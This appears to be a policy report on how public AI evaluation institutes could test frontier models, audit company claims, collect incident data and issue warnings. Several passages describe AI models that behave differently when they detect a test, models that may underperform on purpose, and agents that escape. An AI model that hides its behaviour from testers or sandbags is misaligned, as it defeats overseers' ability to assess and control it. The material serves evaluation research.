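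| ECMWF | Yes, using data that countries share | Yes | ERA5 and the estimates that companies start from | Yes, through national services |
| AISI | Usually, if companies agree | Yes | Comparisons across companies, attacks on safeguards | Ministers often, companies sometimes |
| US centre | Yes, by agreement with five companies | Yes | Clear for Chinese models, mostly unpublished for American ones | Little sign of it in June 2026 |
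| EU AI Office | It can demand models on sale in the EU | No public sign yet | Records that companies would not volunteer | It can recall a model, but has so far only asked questions |
| METR | Company records, by permission | Partly, using the company's data | An outside estimate of how fast a company is moving | Possibly Anthropic's announcement about its threshold |
| FAA, on the 737 MAX | Only fragments about MCAS | Mostly no | Little on MCAS | Yes, it approves aircraft |
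| NIST, on face recognition | Yes | Yes | Error rates by demographic group | Buyers and developers, but it can't ban a product |

Of the bodies in this table, the FAA and the EU AI Office have the strongest legal powers over companies and the weakest records of independent testing. NIST's face recognition team has no such powers and does well on the first three tests. Eight cases are too few to show that power makes a body worse at testing, and regulators have many other jobs. But the FAA's powers didn't make up for its lack of knowledge about MCAS.

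### Where the weather comparison holds

Public weather data made private AI forecasting possible. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, also helps private evaluators, but the help is much smaller. Google would have struggled to train GraphCast without ECMWF's ERA5 data, whereas OpenAI could train the same models without Inspect. Inspect mainly helps small evaluators, who would otherwise have to write their own software. AISI therefore gets less bargaining power from its tools than ECMWF could get from its data.

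The comparison holds better for shared scoring. Forecasters can choose measures of accuracy that flatter them, as AI companies can with tests, so customers in both fields benefit if someone else scores all the competitors in the same way. NIST, which already does this for face recognition, launched a programme in July 2026 in which developers can volunteer AI models for testing on unseen data, with common measures and scoring (NIST, 2026).

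The comparison also holds for warnings. A company that sells hacking tools or protection against them has a commercial interest in how frightened people are. An institute has its own interests, such as a larger budget, but it doesn't gain customers when a particular model looks impressive. It still needs its own evidence for a warning, as the National Weather Service has when it warns of a flood.

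### Companies own the models

The biggest difference from weather is that an AI company can withhold what a public institute needs to study, which nobody can do with the atmosphere. Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and the White House could ask other companies to withhold their models too.

Governments can change the terms on which public institutes get access to AI models. The EU has given its AI Office the power to demand access to models. Nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Weather services also depend on others for some of their data, and NOAA's trials of commercial satellite data show that a public body can manage such dependence.

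This reply works for models that companies sell, but less well for models they use only internally. The internal models may be the most capable ones and the ones speeding up AI research. No open-weight model can substitute for them, and a law about products may not cover them.

A company can also change a model after an institute has tested it. Even without new training, the same model can have materially different abilities when served by two providers, for example because one stores the weights less precisely to save money. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of public institutes, therefore tells evaluators to record the provider, the model version and all the settings.

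An institute could treat a test result like a weather observation, which soon needs replacing. With only an ordinary customer account, it could run the same few hundred questions on the public version of each model every week and investigate any jump in the scores. This wouldn't detect changes in the unprotected version, so the institute would still need the company's help to repeat its most important tests.

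### Models may notice the test

Some models behave differently when they detect a test, whereas observing a storm doesn't change its course. NAAIMES warns that a model may have detected a test even if it never mentions it in its written reasoning, and that researchers still don't know how to measure this.

A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could badly mislead a tester. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 1% of real tasks, but never when it detects a test, and it detects 80% of tests. If an institute runs 500 tests, the model would not detect 100 of them. The chance of seeing no violations in those 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the institute could easily conclude that the model always follows its rules.

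This problem is less serious for tests of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated company network in all 12 attempts, which shows that it has the ability, whether or not it knew the network was fake. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have held back on purpose.

Companies have the same difficulty with their own tests, so that difficulty is a poor argument for leaving the work to them. They do have the advantage of holding records of real use. If an institute discovers a worrying behaviour in a test, it could ask the company to search those records for it and report how often it occurred. The institute would have to trust the company's count or get permission to check a sample, and either way the company would need to protect its customers' privacy.

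### AI forecasts have no daily outcome

A weather service can check today's forecast against tomorrow's weather. If an AI evaluation institute says that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, everyone hopes that no real attempt ever tests the claim, so the institute can be wrong for years without its staff or anyone else noticing.

AI warnings can also change what they predict. A hurricane warning saves lives without changing the hurricane's path, so forecasters can still check whether they predicted the path correctly. If AISI warns a company about a weakness and the company fixes it, no attack follows, so a useful warning looks the same as a false alarm. For a specific weakness, the institute can address this by attacking the model before and after the fix and publishing both results.

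The best reply to the wider problem is that institutes can make other forecasts that do have outcomes. They could publish the probability that a new model will solve a particular test before they run it, or that an open-weight model will match today's best closed model by a certain date. Weather forecasters have scored predictions of this kind since 1950 with the Brier score, which is the average of

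(probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose AISI had given GPT-6 Astra a 20% chance of solving Zero Energy, AISI's hardest hacking test, and an outside forecaster had given it 60%. The model solved the test, so AISI would have scored (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the outsider 0.16. These probabilities are invented, but AISI admitted it had expected the test to remain unsolved for much longer.

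A few dozen such forecasts a year would show whether an institute tends to underestimate progress, but not whether it is good at judging the risk of disasters that have never happened. Weather services have a milder version of this problem with rare storms, and they handle it partly by checking the physics behind a forecast. Evaluators don't yet have a theory of AI models that they could use in the same way.

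### Seven possible products

Given these limits, an institute shouldn't try to copy everything a weather service does. The table compares seven things an institute could produce, with costs judged roughly against the budget of a body like the US centre.

| Product | Cost | Access it needs | Value beyond company testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back tests | High, because models soon solve them | The model, with no copy of the questions left behind | Scores that no developer could have tuned for |
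| Long-run measurements | Moderate | Current and older models | Trends across companies |
| Open tools | Low | None | Cheaper and more comparable outside tests |
| Incident data | Low to moderate | Company records, probably by law | Patterns that no single company can see |
| Classified-domain testing | High | Models without safeguards, ideally their weights | Secret knowledge about weapons and attacks |
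| Checks of company claims | Low for each result | The same model version, questions and settings | A reason to believe the other results |
| Public warnings | Low to issue, high if wrong | Whatever the evidence requires | Advice from a body with no product to sell |

### Held-back tests and long-run measurements

Writing a good held-back test takes months of expert work, and an institute doesn't have to do all of it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* sets out nine criteria for dividing the work among government staff, government contractors, outside groups with grants, and AI companies. The US centre has already worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that Scale published in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale also sells services to AI developers, so the centre should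 do its own check of the test.

Questions sent to a closed model can leak to its developer. An institute can check for this by randomly dividing its questions into two halves and using only one half at first. Suppose a later model scores 80% on the 100 used questions and 65% on the 100 unused ones. The two halves should be about equally hard, and chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 50. The institute would have good reason to suspect that the first half had leaked.

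An institute that measures models over a long period has to keep its tests comparable as well as secret. CAISI, the US centre, says it combined results from 16 sets of tests on 35 models to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier models. If an institute replaces an easy test with a harder one, it has to run some models on both. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in the scores came from the models or the questions.

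An AI institute could do better by adapting the idea of weather reanalysis, rerunning old models on new tests with current prompts and tools. It might find that a 2024 model was more capable than anyone realized at the time, and that part of the apparent progress since then came from better prompts and tools. The computing would cost little compared with writing the tests. But companies retire old closed models, so the institute would need an agreement to keep testing them. It could start with open-weight models, which it can store.

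### Open tools and a second act for AISI

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing after AISI had lost and regained access to new models, want AISI to rely less on testing before release. They propose making Inspect the standard software for public bodies, AI labs and private testing firms. AISI would also help set requirements for British firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify firms that met them. AISI would lead research on problems such as identifying AI agents and tracing what they do.

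One strength of this plan is that the White House can't cancel it. The plan doesn't require access to any unreleased model. It would also use private testers, which will probably grow faster than any government institute.

The proposal would also change AISI's job. AISI can now criticize almost anyone, but it would have a reason to be gentle with a British industry it was responsible for building up. The paper says AISI would need a political decision to widen its mandate. It also warns against overstretching AISI's technical staff, and setting requirements for an industry would add many meetings to their work. The part about Inspect is the safest to adopt, because the software already has users abroad and costs little to maintain.

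A deeper objection to moving away from the newest models is that people trust AISI's tools and advice partly because its staff regularly test the most capable systems. If they stopped, their knowledge would be out of date within months. AISI should do the other work in addition to pre-release testing, and as something useful to continue when a company or government cuts off its access to models.

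### What the international network has agreed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first joint test, on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B, was mainly meant to compare methods. Members agreed to the present name in December 2025, when Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

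The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, a guide for outside evaluators who use existing tests and score them by computer. Its most useful advice concerns elicitation. An evaluator should first try two to five questions by hand, then adjust prompts and settings on 70–80% of the remaining material, and keep the other 20–30% for the final score. The three sets must not overlap, or the final score may be too high.

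NAAIMES also advises evaluators to keep full records of each test, compare automated grading with human grading, and look for cheating. A new testing firm that followed this advice would avoid many expensive mistakes.

The document leaves out the kinds of testing that governments most need: tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. Ten members with different laws and interests could probably agree on the easier material sooner, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members plan to give particular attention to agents next. In its current form, the guide would have been of limited help with Zero Energy or the July incident.

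The paper advises evaluators to use their first few questions to check that results are roughly consistent with the developer's scores, and to investigate large differences. This can reveal that a provider is serving a faulty version of the model. But a model with a true score of 80% will get three or fewer of five questions right about 26% of the time, even when nothing is wrong. An evaluator who kept changing the setup until the score matched the developer's would be doing little more than repeating the developer's result. To avoid this, evaluators should decide in advance which faults they will look for, and publish any difference that remains.

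Members have also published their own advice. France's institute recommends that evaluators with little money first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold dangerous data and details of successful attacks.

Smaller institutes can also test what the large ones tend to miss. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* notes that safeguards may work differently in different languages. Kenya could use an ordinary customer account to test whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Swahili. American companies can run such tests too, but have less reason to prioritize them.

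### Incident data

Companies know about their own accidents but not most of their rivals'. A public institute could collect reports from all of them and find, for example, that agents from several companies escape in the same way. Collecting reports would cost much less than writing new tests.

To compare companies' incident counts, an institute also needs to know how much each company uses its agents and how carefully it looks for problems. Suppose one company reports 10 escapes in a million hours of agent use, and another reports 2 in 50,000 hours. The first has five times as many incidents, but the second has four times the rate, at 40 per million hours. A company that monitors its agents well will also report more incidents than one that doesn't, so ranking companies by reported incidents would make the more careful one look worse.

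If reporting were voluntary, the companies with the most to hide would not report. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* suggests that the White House study whether the US centre's successor needs an incident reporting system and the power to demand evidence, which the National Transportation Safety Board can do after a plane crash. The board investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines, which makes it a good model for an institute that wants companies to be frank. In the EU, the AI Office receives incident reports and can also fine the companies that send them, so their lawyers will probably read every report first.

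### Testing with secret knowledge

Only a government can safely test whether a model knows how to design a nuclear weapon, because the people who write and mark the test need to know the answers. This is the clearest case of a public institute adding something a company can't. The testing also requires staff with security clearance, secure buildings and computers that a hostile state can't break into.

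The Federation of American Scientists proposes expanding the US centre to do this work. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, roughly four to ten times the centre's 2026 funding. It would test models for catastrophic risks, fund research and advise the president in an emergency. Its own secure computers would need 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than companies use for training. Staff could run a company's model directly on these computers and examine its internal workings.

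The computers are the best part of the plan, because they would reduce the centre's dependence on companies' servers. But they would be useless for closed models if companies refused to hand over the weights. According to the plan, the centre would also create an unacceptable risk of theft without very strong security. It would make sense to agree on access with at least one company before spending money on the building.

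The plan would also make the centre's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, able to deliver urgent warnings directly. The figures date from mid-2025, before the White House removed a director after four days and reportedly told the centre to stop publishing. Those events make closer ties to the president look more dangerous, unless a law also protects the centre's right to publish.

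Secret testing makes it hard for outsiders to catch mistakes. Under the June 2026 executive order, the head of the NSA helps set the classified standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes an independent check by federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and they don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government.

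Publishing the rules would also help. The White House completed its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The White House could tell the public what kinds of ability it tests for, and what happens when a model has them, without revealing the test questions.

### How many company results should an institute rerun?

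A company may publish hundreds of results with a new model. An institute can't repeat them all, but it can repeat a random sample. Suppose a company reports 200 results and has inflated 10 of them. The institute reruns 20 at random and recognizes any inflated result among them.

The chance that the first result it picks is honest is 190/200. If it is, 189 of the remaining 199 are honest, and so on. The chance that all 20 are honest is

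190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181 ≈ 0.34

The chance of finding at least one inflated result is therefore 1 − 0.34, or about 66%. The table gives this chance for different numbers of reruns, and for a company that has inflated only two results.

| Results rerun | Chance of catching a company that inflated 10 | Chance if it inflated only 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 66% | 19% |
| 40 | 90% | 36% |
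| 51 | 95% | 45% |

Rerunning a random tenth of the results gives the institute a good chance of catching frequent cheating, but a poor chance of catching a company that cheats on only one or two of the most important results. The institute should always rerun the few results on which a release decision depends, and choose the rest at random. Repeating the checks at each launch also makes cheating more likely to be caught. If a company inflated 10 of 200 results at each of three launches, an institute that reran 20 at random each time would have about a 96% chance of catching it at least once.

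The example generously assumes that the company publishes its results before it learns which ones the institute will check, that it supplies the same model, questions and settings, and that the institute recognizes every inflated result it reruns. If the institute recognized only half of those, its chance of finding one would fall from 66% to about 40%.

The example also assumes that an honest result never looks inflated. Models give different answers from one run to the next, so some honest scores will be lower the second time. If 5% of honest results failed the check by chance, an institute that reran 20 of them would have a 64% chance of wrongly suspecting at least one, almost the same as its chance of catching the cheat. It should therefore repeat any failed test before accusing anyone. Requiring a second, independent failure would cut the chance of a false accusation among the 20 to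 about 5%.

Finding one inflated result in a sample of 20 also gives little information about how many there are among the 200, since it is consistent with any number from one to more than 40. The institute should next check many more of the 200.

If a score is too low because the company didn't try hard to draw out the model's ability, a spot check is also likely to miss the problem. Following the company's instructions exactly would give the same low score.

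A spot check also cannot detect selective reporting, because every result in a company's report can be accurate while the report as a whole misleads. The US centre reran one of DeepSeek's results and found it accurate, but DeepSeek's choice of tests made its model look about six months closer to the leading American models than the centre's tests did. An institute therefore needs its own tests as well as spot checks.

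Spot checks are still the best use of a small institute's budget. The company pays to write the tests, and the possibility of a check gives it a reason to report all its results accurately, including those the institute never reruns.

### Judging a company's discovery within days

Companies now use their models to make discoveries that governments have to assess quickly. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published research in which unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on a type of encryption. The attack would run on a future quantum computer and concerned the mathematics behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which NIST had chosen because they should resist such computers.

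Three days later NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards. It urged organisations to speed up their move to the new encryption, starting with their most important systems.

NIST could respond so quickly because it already had the experts. An agency that started hiring on 30 November could not have given a useful response by 3 December. NIST says it has worked on cryptography for more than 50 years. The new standards came out of an eight-year project in which cryptographers from around the world proposed methods and tried to break each other's (NIST, 2024). NIST also had recent experience with discoveries made by AI. In July 2026, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature method NIST was considering, according to CyberScoop.

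NIST had an interest in the answer because it was judging its own standards, but outsiders had also examined the results. Anthropic gave them to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, two weeks before publication. NIST may also have seen them early. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG concluded that the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards" and explained why.

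Both standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Breaking the encryption requires solving a problem about such a grid that is very hard without the secret key. The standards use grids with a repeating structure, built from blocks of size 256, because these are more efficient. Anthropic's attack exploits that structure, and the work it needs grows much more slowly with block size than cryptographers had believed. But the more secure versions of the standards use more blocks of the same size, and at that size the new attack is far slower than older ones. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions.

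The panel expected the attack to improve and recommended that NIST also approve encryption based on different mathematics. NIST's confidence therefore applies to the standards as of December 2026, and the agency will have to keep checking them.

Cryptography is a favourable case for a public body. A proof can be checked on its own, so NIST could assess Anthropic's work without access to the model that produced it. An AI institute assessing a company's claim about a model usually has to run the model. Even in cryptography, some of the evidence was available only to the company. CIRG asked AI labs to reveal which other systems their models had tried and failed to break, and how much effort they had spent on each, because a failed attack is useful evidence of security only if the attacker tried hard.

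### When to warn the public

In the same week, on 2 December, the NSA and two other American bodies issued a warning that outsiders could not check. They said AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new encryption.

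The agencies had good reason to leave out the details, which could have helped attackers. The NSA employs many cryptographers, so it could judge the discoveries for itself. An AI institute that repeated a company's secret finding without that expertise would only be relaying the company's claim under the government's name, and readers couldn't distinguish this from an independent assessment. The institute should at least say whether its own staff had reproduced the finding.

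Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding whether a warning justifies action: act if

probability of harm > cost of protection / loss prevented

Suppose an urgent software update would cost a hospital £50,000 in staff time and cancelled appointments, and would prevent a £1 million loss if hackers attacked. The hospital should install it if the chance of an attack is above 5%. A warning that a model "could" attack hospitals doesn't help the hospital decide, because "could" might mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance. Institutes should give a probability range, even a wide one, and say by what date they expect the danger to arrive.

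Public institutes can sometimes warn people in advance about open-weight models. When the British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, Moonshot AI planned to release the weights at the end of the month, according to AISI. Companies and hospitals had about a week to prepare before anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards.
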